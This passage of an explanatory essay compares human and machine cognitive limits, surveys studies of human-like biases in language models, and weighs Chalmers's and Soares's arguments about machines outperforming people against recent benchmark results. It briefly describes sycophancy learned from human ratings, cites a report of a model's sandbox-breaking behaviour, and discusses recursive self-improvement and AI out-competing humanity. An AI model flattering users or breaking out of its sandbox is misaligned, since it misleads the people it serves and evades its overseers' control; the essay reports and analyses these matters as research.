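The gap in computation is smaller and less certain. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s a brain would do about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took nearly 40 times as many. If the brain instead runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's upper figure, the training took less than half as many operations as a brain would do by that age.

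Training also has to be done only once, because every copy gets the result. A person reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need almost 90,000 years to read Llama's training text, which a data centre can process within months. Machines can therefore make up for inefficient learning where there is plenty to read or practise on, but this is much harder with a rare disease or a new kind of engine, for which little data exists.

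## Psychological limits and whether machines inherit them

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so a model without nerve cells could still pick up human habits of thought, including some that limit what people can do. People can keep only about four unrelated items in working memory at once. They get tired and bored, and emotions and self-interest sway their decisions. They also make systematic errors of judgement, known as cognitive biases.

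One psychological limit is that the framing of a question can change people's choices. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people imagined receiving $1,000 and then chose between a further $500 for certain and a 50% chance of a further $1,000. Most took the certain $500. When the starting amount was $2,000 and the choice was between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000, most took the gamble. In both cases, people were choosing between ending up with $1,500 for certain and having an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000.

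### Defects or sensible shortcuts

Kahneman and Tversky attributed such biases to heuristics, mental shortcuts that are fast but unreliable. If biases are just defects, someone designing a mind could leave them out.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, defend a different view. They think it is unfair to compare people with an ideal reasoner that has unlimited time and memory. The right comparison is with the best use anyone could make of a human brain. On this standard, the best heuristic is the one with the highest value of

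expected benefit of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

Anchoring, the tendency for estimates to stay close to a starting number, can be sensible when thinking takes time. Someone who doesn't know a quantity starts with a guess and adjusts it in steps. Each step takes as long as the one before but improves the estimate less, so it is better to stop while the estimate is still a little too close to the first guess. People don't have to work out when to stop, because evolution and experience can give them the habit of stopping at about the right time.

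*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* explains the availability bias in a similar way. People overestimate how often extreme events such as car crashes happen, because crashes come to mind more easily than safe drives. But someone with time to consider only a few possibilities may do well to consider the ones that matter most.

This approach could excuse almost any mistake, since a theorist can always suppose that avoiding it would have taken too much time or mental effort. Lieder and Griffiths recognise this danger and want researchers to measure those demands independently. They also say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. In one planning task, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time.

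### When one thought is enough

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, calculate how long it is worth thinking about a decision. For example, a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel can imagine one way the traffic might be and see which route would be faster. Each imagined situation is a sample, and more likely situations come to mind more often. More samples lead to better choices, but they take time that could go to other decisions.

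Suppose a right choice earns $1, a wrong one costs $1, acting takes four seconds and each sample takes one second. The odds vary from one decision to the next, with all odds equally likely. These are the average results of ten minutes of decisions:

| Samples per decision | Right choices | Decisions made | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 150 | $0 |
| 1 | 67% | 120 | $40 |
| 3 | 70% | 86 | $34 |
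| 11 | 73% | 40 | $18 |

Even someone who always knew the exact odds would be right only 75% of the time, so the first sample gives most of the possible benefit. Vul and colleagues find that, with these payoffs, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling.

A person who decides this way can look irrational. If the bridge is faster on 70% of days, they will choose it on only 70% of days and be right 58% of the time, whereas always choosing it would make them right 70% of the time. People often behave like this, and psychologists call it probability matching. Lieder and Griffiths note that people move towards always choosing the better option as the stakes rise, as the theory predicts.

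The best strategy changes when thinking takes less time. If a machine needed only a millisecond per sample and still took four seconds to act, it would win about $50 with one sample per decision and about $72 with a hundred. Deciding from one sample, a sensible shortcut for a person, would therefore be a mistake for this machine.

### Griffiths's three limits

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) extends this reasoning to human intelligence as a whole. Griffiths argues that three limits shape the problems human minds have to solve, and therefore what those minds are like.

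The first limit is time. A life contains less than a million hours of experience, and some lessons must be learned much faster. An ancestor who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. People therefore need strong built-in assumptions, which evolution helps to provide. Griffiths compares this to *metalearning*, in which an inner loop learns each of many tasks from a little data, while an outer loop adjusts the learner's starting point so that the inner loop works better. AI developers can often collect more data instead.

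The second limit is computation. Each person has only one brain to compute with, so people break problems into parts and set subgoals. Researchers have used computers to show that no scrambled Rubik's cube needs more than 20 moves to solve. The fastest human solvers use about 50, but their methods fit in a short booklet because they go through stages, such as finishing one side. A system with enough computing power could plan the whole solution without subgoals. Griffiths thinks this is why some moves by AI programs seem alien to Go experts. The moves slightly improve the chance of winning much later and serve no goal that a person would recognise.

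The third limit is communication. People can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they need language, teaching and writing. Griffiths suggests that culture may work like a parallel algorithm. Each person holds one hypothesis, and people whose hypotheses explain the evidence well attract more learners in the next generation. The group can then approximate a calculation that would be too large for any one member.

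Griffiths concludes that a machine without these limits may have "a different flavor of intelligence". It might not be like a person with the limits removed. People are versatile partly because they reuse what they learned on one task to solve another, and they have to do this because their limits keep them from solving every problem from the beginning. A machine without those limits might never develop the same habit.

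Language models fit this argument less well than Go programs do. They use language and break problems into steps, even though developers can copy them freely. This is partly because they learn from human writing, and partly because they have limited computation for each word they produce, so working in steps helps them too. Griffiths allows for this, since he expects machines to resemble people when they face similar limits, as a space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth would.

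### Human biases in language models

Researchers can measure a bias in a language model by giving it two versions of a question that differ only in a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. Kraishan (2026) did this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* with seven models from four families, using 30 management scenarios and 12,350 requests. In an anchoring scenario, for example, the researcher might ask in both versions how much of a budget to allocate, but in one version first ask whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%.

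The score is the change in the model's average answer, divided by the length of the answer scale. If the anchor moves the average from 5 to 6.6 on a scale from 1 to 11, the score is 1.6 ÷ 10 = 0.16. A negative score means the model's average moved in the opposite direction from people's.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Stay close to a number they have just seen | 0.16 |
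| Availability | Overestimate events that come easily to mind | −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment | Continue with a failing plan because they chose it | −0.07 |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 |
| Framing | Choose differently when gains become losses | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | Give a loss more weight than an equal gain | −0.59 |

Each bias was tested with just five scenarios, so only the results for anchoring and framing were statistically reliable. The wording changed the models' answers in an unusual direction, so the negative framing score doesn't mean that the models were rational.

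Kraishan also tested whether longer reasoning reduces bias. Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered immediately, and using more reasoning tokens did not reliably reduce bias. But the models mostly reasoned only briefly. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 on any question. The study is therefore weak evidence about models that reason for an hour. Telling the models to restate every number in the question lowered the anchoring score by only 0.015, which could have been chance.

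Models seem much less prone to anchoring when they know the answer. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), anchors had a negligible effect on questions such as how many countries Africa has, and three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, in 93% to nearly 100% of cases. A question about a budget, by contrast, has no correct answer to recall. The six models in the study reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 human effects. None showed probability matching, and all chose the likelier option, which only 30% of people did.

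### Which biases shrink in newer models

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models and found that the share consistent with a human bias ranged from 18% to 57% across models. Larger models generally gave fewer biased answers. On framing questions, the share was 74% for Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini and 18% for its larger, newer phi-4.

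But some of their questions are doubtful tests. One describes an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in a shirt and dress trousers. Anyone who guesses that the person in the shirt is the therapist counts as biased, even though clothes are evidence of someone's job. So the overall percentages probably exaggerate how irrational the models were.

Errors of belief and unusual preferences can also change differently from one model version to the next. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models ten questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, and six about preferences, such as choosing between gambles. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the belief questions correctly, and the later Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. On the preference questions, Anthropic's Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six, and the later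 Claude 3 Opus did so on four.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the trend in preferences may not have lasted. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that reasoning models choose the option with the highest expected gain unless told otherwise, and show only weak loss aversion. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the classic errors. This is progress, though models train on many books and web pages that contain the classic puzzles and their solutions. Kraishan's less familiar scenarios suggest that new wording can still influence a model.

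### How training passes on biases

A language model could pick up human biases in either of the two usual stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict a huge amount of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from examples of good answers and often from people's ratings of its own answers.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by fine-tuning each of two models on its own examples and on the other's. They repeated this three times with different random settings and measured 32 biases. Versions that shared pretraining had more similar biases than versions that shared fine-tuning data. A check with two other models gave the same result. The models were small by current standards, but the experiment is good evidence that many biases come from the pretraining text and that fine-tuning makes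 them stronger or weaker.

A model can even copy a bias from text that warns against it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 research papers that described loss aversion as a bias. The more loss aversion a paper reported in people, the more the models showed in their own choices. But the researchers had told the models to answer using only the information provided, which may have encouraged them to imitate the papers.

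Another of their experiments is more convincing. They told the models about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show that people like Tenits better, since 12 is more than 11. The models still tended to choose Tenits when choosing for themselves.

Training on human ratings can add further biases. Suppose people prefer an answer that agrees with them 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. Training that rewards the preferred answer can make the model agree far more than 55% of the time, because agreeing always has the better chance of being rewarded. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that sycophancy is more common in larger models with more training of this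 kind. Bini and colleagues suspect that human ratings also made newer models' preferences more human.

Telling a model to avoid biases does not reliably make it less biased. In *CogBias* (2026), such instructions raised the average accuracy of three models on framing questions by 6.6 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 21 points on questions about hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. The instructions may have led the models to stop using rules of thumb that were working. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that developers should check how well a bias works in practice before trying to remove it.

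### Errors that people do not share

Language models also make mistakes that have no close human counterpart. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested, unlike people, tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas however the question was worded. Such a model might say no when asked whether to keep a promise, and no again when asked whether to break it.

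The models also had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning that they more often preferred doing nothing to acting. But the study of digital twins found the opposite in a question about vaccination, where between 0.2% and 9.4% of the models' answers refused the vaccine, compared with about 45% of people's. The models were probably trained on a lot of advice in favour of vaccines, so their answers may reflect that advice more than any general attitude to action. A bias measured on one topic may therefore not predict bias on another well.

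Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that just relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgement. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review of research on how models choose products, reports that models are more consistent than people when choosing between gambles but more susceptible to nudges, which change how options are presented without changing the options themselves.

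### Working memory and context length

The closest thing a language model has to working memory is its context, the text it can take into account at once. Human working memory holds about four items, while some models accept a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, though they may not use all of this text reliably.

Language models and people are both subject to proactive interference, in which older information disrupts recall of newer information. Suppose a hospital log contains hundreds of blood pressure readings for each of several patients, and someone asks a model for each patient's latest reading. The answers are near the end of the log, but in similar tests, models make more errors as the number of earlier readings grows, often by giving an old value. According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), the effect is much larger in models than in people. The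 survey also describes how the order of information can change a model's answer, with early items often having too much influence.

In Haznitrama and colleagues' box-searching test, several models also did badly despite having a complete record of their moves. A context is therefore more like a long document than a large working memory, because the model can consult any part of it but may look at the wrong one. Developers can give models tools that avoid this problem, such as a simple program that stores only the latest reading for each patient.

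### Fatigue, emotion and self-interest

Machines do not inherit fatigue, because it comes from human biology. A model reviewing contracts will read the ten-thousandth as carefully as the first if it starts each one with an empty context. Boredom may help people by making them abandon tasks that are no longer worth the time. A machine does not need boredom, but it still needs some way to decide when to stop, because its computing time could go to other work.

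Emotion is a less clear case. The experiments in *Sparks of Rationality* induced emotions in models, through the prompt or by changing the network's internal activity, and the models' choices shifted in the same directions as people's do. This doesn't show that the models felt anything, because human writing contains many descriptions of how frightened or angry people behave, and a model can reproduce that behavior.

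Self-interest evolved because it helped animals survive and reproduce, and a model has no such history. Cheung and colleagues found that models gave more altruistic answers than people did in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. But the models had nothing to lose, and raters are likely to reward generous answers. A better test would use an agent that has to compete with others to reach its own goal.

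Machines can avoid tiredness and boredom completely, and largely avoid the small capacity of human working memory. They can still pick up anchoring and emotional patterns from the human text they are trained on, and a tendency to please from human ratings of their answers. Developers can change both the text and the ratings, so they have more control over these limits than anyone has over those of the human brain. But they don't yet know how to remove one bias without sometimes making another worse.

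## From fewer limits to better performance across tasks

Having fewer limits than a person does not make a machine better than people across tasks. A pocket calculator never tires, for example, but it can only do arithmetic. Step 5 of Soares's argument therefore needs another reason to expect better performance in many domains. The philosopher David Chalmers offered one in *The Singularity* (2010).

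### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers argues as follows:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.

Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, and "superintelligence" to mean a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His paper defines these levels, though nobody knows how to measure the difference in intelligence between a mouse and a genius. A critic writing for IEET, a technology think tank, complained that Chalmers had refused to define them in a talk.

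The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Developers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, or train it for longer, and Chalmers calls such methods "extendible". Copying a brain is not extendible in this way, because a more exact copy would not be any cleverer. Chalmers expects human-level AI either to come from an extendible method or to help people find one. This expectation has held up well, since developers built today's models mostly by extending one method with larger networks, more data and more training.

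For the third premise, Chalmers draws on the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself, and so on. The argument requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

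If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious problem of this kind. He also admits that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another, such as a logarithmic one. The percentages are therefore meaningful only if the scale matches what people ordinarily mean by "much more intelligent".

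All three premises assume that nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that someone decides not to continue, while Prinz (2013) thinks human life may end first. Both possibilities matter a great deal in practice, but they concern whether anyone will build such a machine, and Step 5 is only about whether a machine could outperform people.

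Chalmers then restates the argument without assuming that intelligence is one thing. He needs one ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming, and other abilities that increase along with it. The link can be indirect, since an excellent programmer who is a hopeless negotiator might still be able to build a program that negotiates well. The outcome could therefore be many specialised systems, all built by a system that specialises in building them. Programming skill may not be enough to build a good artificial surgeon or diplomat, because such systems also need suitable data and practice.

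### Three meanings of "better than humans"

People who say that machines will outperform humans may mean any of these:

- **Most people:** the machine is better than most people at most tasks.
- **The best person:** for each task, the machine is better than the best human at that task.
- **Organised humanity:** the machine achieves more than people can when they work together, with their institutions and tools.

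Most people have never learned to do most tasks, so it is fairly easy to be better than most people at most of them. For example, few people can draft a will, read an X-ray and translate Finnish. A machine that did all three as well as a mediocre professional would be ahead of nearly everyone.

Beating the best person at each task is much harder, but it does not require a single capacity either. A box of 1,000 specialist programs behind a sorter could do this for 1,000 tasks, if each program outperformed the world's leading expert at its task. For a 1,001st task, someone would have to build another program, or the box would have to contain something that could build one, such as Chalmers's programmer.

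Organised humanity is harder to beat because it already gives many tasks to its best people, has others check their work and lets each generation build on the last. An AI system with the skills of many experts would lose to a well-run company of less gifted people if it could not divide up a large project. People can also use AI, so the comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI. AI alone does not outperform the combination as long as people still add something useful.

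Soares considers the objection that an AI could never out-compete humanity as a whole, because it would have to work with people and join their economy. He answers that people coordinate more slowly and less well than software could, and that technologically superior groups have often dominated their rivals. He calls this the least certain of his four claims, though he expects it to be true. The comparison with software is less convincing now that developers have found it hard to get teams of AI agents to divide up work.

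### Waiting for experiments and institutions

A common objection to the last step is that progress depends on experiments, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. Suppose developing a treatment takes ten years, six spent thinking and four waiting for the results of a trial. A team that thought a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in about two days, but the trial would still take four years, so the whole project would be only 2.5 times faster.

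In MIRI's essay, Soares replies that many interesting experiments can be sped up. He finds it hard to believe that people running at a thousand times normal speed wouldn't outperform the same people at normal speed, especially since they could quickly develop better tools. In the example, the fast team would have the equivalent of 4,000 years to think during the four-year trial. Most of that time might be wasted for lack of data, but the team could use some of it to design a shorter trial.

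Soares's reply is good enough for step 5, which only compares machines with humans. Human researchers also have to wait for the trial, so the delay reduces the machine's lead but does not reverse it. The objection is much stronger against Chalmers's third premise, because it gives a reason to think that superintelligence would not follow soon.

Much the same is true of institutions. A new drug needs a regulator's approval, a factory and doctors who trust it, and a chemist cannot supply these by being more intelligent. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, ran into this problem in an experiment he describes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects that local governments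 were planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues.

Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped the experiment before any sales because the model had assumed that infrastructure it still needed would be easy to create, and he worried that customers would pay for something poor. He suspects that a few hours of human work a week could provide what was missing. If so, the institutions were a smaller obstacle than they seem, because a machine can use people to deal with them, as a foreign company uses local lawyers.

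### Diminishing returns

Extra intelligence helps little with some tasks. Two competent players of noughts and crosses always draw, so a genius would do no better. Weather forecasts are limited because small errors in measurement grow. If these errors double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend a forecast by only about 20 days, and a cleverer forecaster with the same measurements would gain less. A machine could at best equal people at noughts and crosses, and might be only slightly better at forecasting the weather.

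Returns could also diminish in the design of AI itself, the case that matters for Chalmers. He replies that even among humans, small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, since Turing also had a rare education and the work of other mathematicians to build on. Chalmers's better reply is that even if intelligence grew only slightly, a large increase in speed would produce some of the same effects.

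AI does a good deal of AI research, so we now have some direct evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and observed no strong diminishing returns. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that matters most here, so outsiders cannot check it.

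OpenAI's figures, which the Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), suggest a smaller effect. By OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Meanwhile, the work that agents did for each researcher rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day. These figures suggest steeply diminishing returns, though much of the extra work was probably too recent to have improved a finished model. Both estimates also use an index on which the distances between scores depend on modelling assumptions.

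### Mathematics and physics

AI's lead over the best people is clearest in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The question, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, had been open since the late 1970s. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Aaronson had already reported OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate solutions is as hard as exactly solving some of the hardest puzzles in computing.

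According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

Physics provides less famous examples. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two open problems about black holes and quantum gravity that Fable 5.2 solved. For one, physicists had begun a calculation in 2003 and abandoned it as too laborious, and the model finished it largely on its own.

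On these problems, AI did better than any individual and better than whole research communities had in decades. This still falls short of the standard that Genewein and colleagues set, because nobody had assigned tens of thousands of coordinated experts to any of them. The models had also learned from what those communities had published. Mathematics avoids most of the bottlenecks, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof, so progress in medicine may not be as rapid.

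### Unfamiliar puzzles

Other kinds of tasks show how quickly models have improved and how differently researchers define success:

| Test | Earlier score | Latest score | Standard for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% (spring 2026) | 100% (November 2026) | Completing new games about as efficiently as a typical person |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | Matching a professional freelancer's work |
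| OpenAI research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (autumn 2026) | Finishing the task without help |

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal, and needs to use few moves to score well. In the spring, ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reported a score of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and models from Google and Anthropic score over 97%. GPT-6.2 Astra also scores 95.8% on the older visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where average people score about 60%. The comparison of people and models on four abilities left the ranking on abstract puzzles unclear in August, and is now out of date on this point.

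ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2, used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human baseline came from tests of about 500 members of the public. The model's score depended on the software connecting it to the games. Its best score was 99.9%, with software that preserved its earlier reasoning. It scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes.

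A median is the right baseline for testing whether AI is better than most people, but not whether it is better than the best. ARC Prize originally used the second-best human player on each level as the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important, because in at least one game an early choice could rule out the shortest solution.

The AI runs were also expensive. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score cost almost $19,000, which is well over $100 a game, since the run covered only some of the benchmark's 135 games. ARC Prize paid people less than $18. Counting moves also leaves out what a model learned beforehand, which Chollet's definition of intelligence would include. People and programs have submitted nearly a million results on the public games, so developers have had plenty of chances to practise the format, though not the particular games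 in the test.

### Paid work

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025) tests AI on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork. It includes 240 projects by 358 freelancers, in fields such as audio, animation and architecture. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Expert reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

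The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave the record in July as 15.8%. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen reports in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on 10 November, while the next-best model had 21.3%. Models did best at sound effects, logos, reports and finding data. They had the most trouble with projects whose many files must fit together, such as a 3D model of a house that has to look right from every side. GPT-6.2 Astra came out a week after this ranking, so the record may already be higher.

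The 41.3% score compares Fable 5.2 with professionals who chose the job and do that kind of work for a living. Nobody has tested how many of the 240 projects a randomly chosen adult could complete, but the number would surely be small. Fable 5.2 is therefore probably better than most people at most of these projects, but it falls short of a competent specialist on 58.7% of them. The index also leaves out physical work and any job that requires talking to the client.

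OpenAI's own test of professional work, GDPval v2, is less informative here because the reported result compares two models, with no human baseline. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. The same article mentions a test on spreadsheets and reports, where the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It got each of the other 37.5% wrong at least once, which would matter to an employer.

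Epoch AI tested the newest models on work that its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that all six models fell short of the standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index. The study covers one small organisation's work, but it is the best current evidence that skilled people still outperform the models on some ordinary office tasks.

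### Long software tasks and robots

METR measures progress in software with a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 50% of the time. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. The margin was so wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the test. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

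The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how difficult it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

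Real work seems harder than the benchmarks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that test designers favour tasks a computer can grade, which leaves out much of the mess of actual jobs. OpenAI's figures support this. Its agents finish fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8. They succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models. However, staff may have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

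The best recent robotics result comes from a simulation. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than other leading models did, and better than most AI systems built for robots. It has also used real robots to unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube, and Anthropic says it improved even at robot tasks it had never explicitly trained on. The simulation has no human score, so we can't tell from it how close the model is to a person. But most children can easily unscrew a bottle cap, so its use as a demonstration suggests that people are still well ahead at housework, which would fit Moravec's paradox.

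### Whether human-level general intelligence is already here

In February 2026, before most of these results, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answered yes. Its four authors work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent.

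Chen and colleagues argue that people judge one another's intelligence from accumulating evidence rather than a single decisive test, and that AI should be judged the same way. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises the three levels of evidence they use. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second is gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues think leading language models have reached the first two levels, and that human-level intelligence does not require the third. Since they wrote, AI has arguably reached the third level as well, with the proofs in mathematics.

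Chen and colleagues also object to sceptics who respond to each success by predicting failure at something slightly harder. The history of ARC-AGI-3 shows why this complaint is fair. They assume that humans have general intelligence, which LeCun would presumably not accept. They set aside the view that nobody has it because they consider it coherent but too remote from most discussion of AI.

Others in the field disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said that AGI was here, according to Latent Space. ARC Prize calls the model a major milestone but does not claim it is AGI, because its test games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Mollick sets a higher standard than Chen and colleagues, requiring AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer.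 He thinks Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it.

Mollick's examples illustrate the remaining gap. He asked the model to recreate a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game. The model fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but it had identified none of them on its own. He also asked for original research in entrepreneurship. The model found that when Colorado cut its fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, apparently without a matching rise in real business activity. Mollick thought the design was clever and close to a real contribution, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

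Someone could reply that plenty of intelligent people write papers that are too long, so the stronger case against Chen and colleagues is that most models don't learn on the job. A new employee who keeps making the same mistake can usually learn to stop, and may be excellent after a year. Most models don't change after training, so they have to rely on notes. Olympiad problems and conversations are too short to reveal this weakness, which may partly explain why models with extraordinary test scores are still not good enough for Epoch.

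If general intelligence means a wide range of abilities, Chen and colleagues are right, at least for work on a computer. No person can do everything either, and few could match the range of a current model. But their conclusion concerns the level of a typical human or a good specialist, so it gives little support to the claim that machines will beat the best person at every task.

### What the uneven results mean

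One model can solve a problem that physicists had failed to solve for two decades and still fall short of the standard for an ordinary office job. This is evidence against the idea that a single ability determines how well a system does at everything, but only weak evidence against the prediction that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, because so many gaps have closed within months.

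Part of the unevenness may come from differences in how easily developers can tell success from failure. A computer can check a proof or count the moves in a game, so a model can practise on millions of attempts with reliable feedback. Nobody can automatically check whether a course on poetry is dull. If this explanation is right, the remaining human advantages should be mostly in work where quality is a matter of judgement, and they should shrink as developers find better ways to judge it. The explanation fits less well with the low success rate for code that runs finished models, since developers can usually test whether code works.

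A lasting human lead at one important kind of task would refute the claim that machines will be better at everything, but not Soares's claim about many tasks. The best evidence for such a lead would be model scores that stayed well below those of skilled people for several generations, despite heavy investment. If models improved only at tasks that developers had specifically trained them for, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, that would also count against the claim about everything, because people would keep their lead at rare and unprofitable tasks.

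One thing to watch is whether people remain better than AI agents at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. OpenAI's staff say that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people, though one researcher credited an agent with important suggestions. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months to keep their AI agents. But staff think they are still better than the agents at choosing promising research. One of them, quoted by ixbt.com, was not at all sure this would last long.
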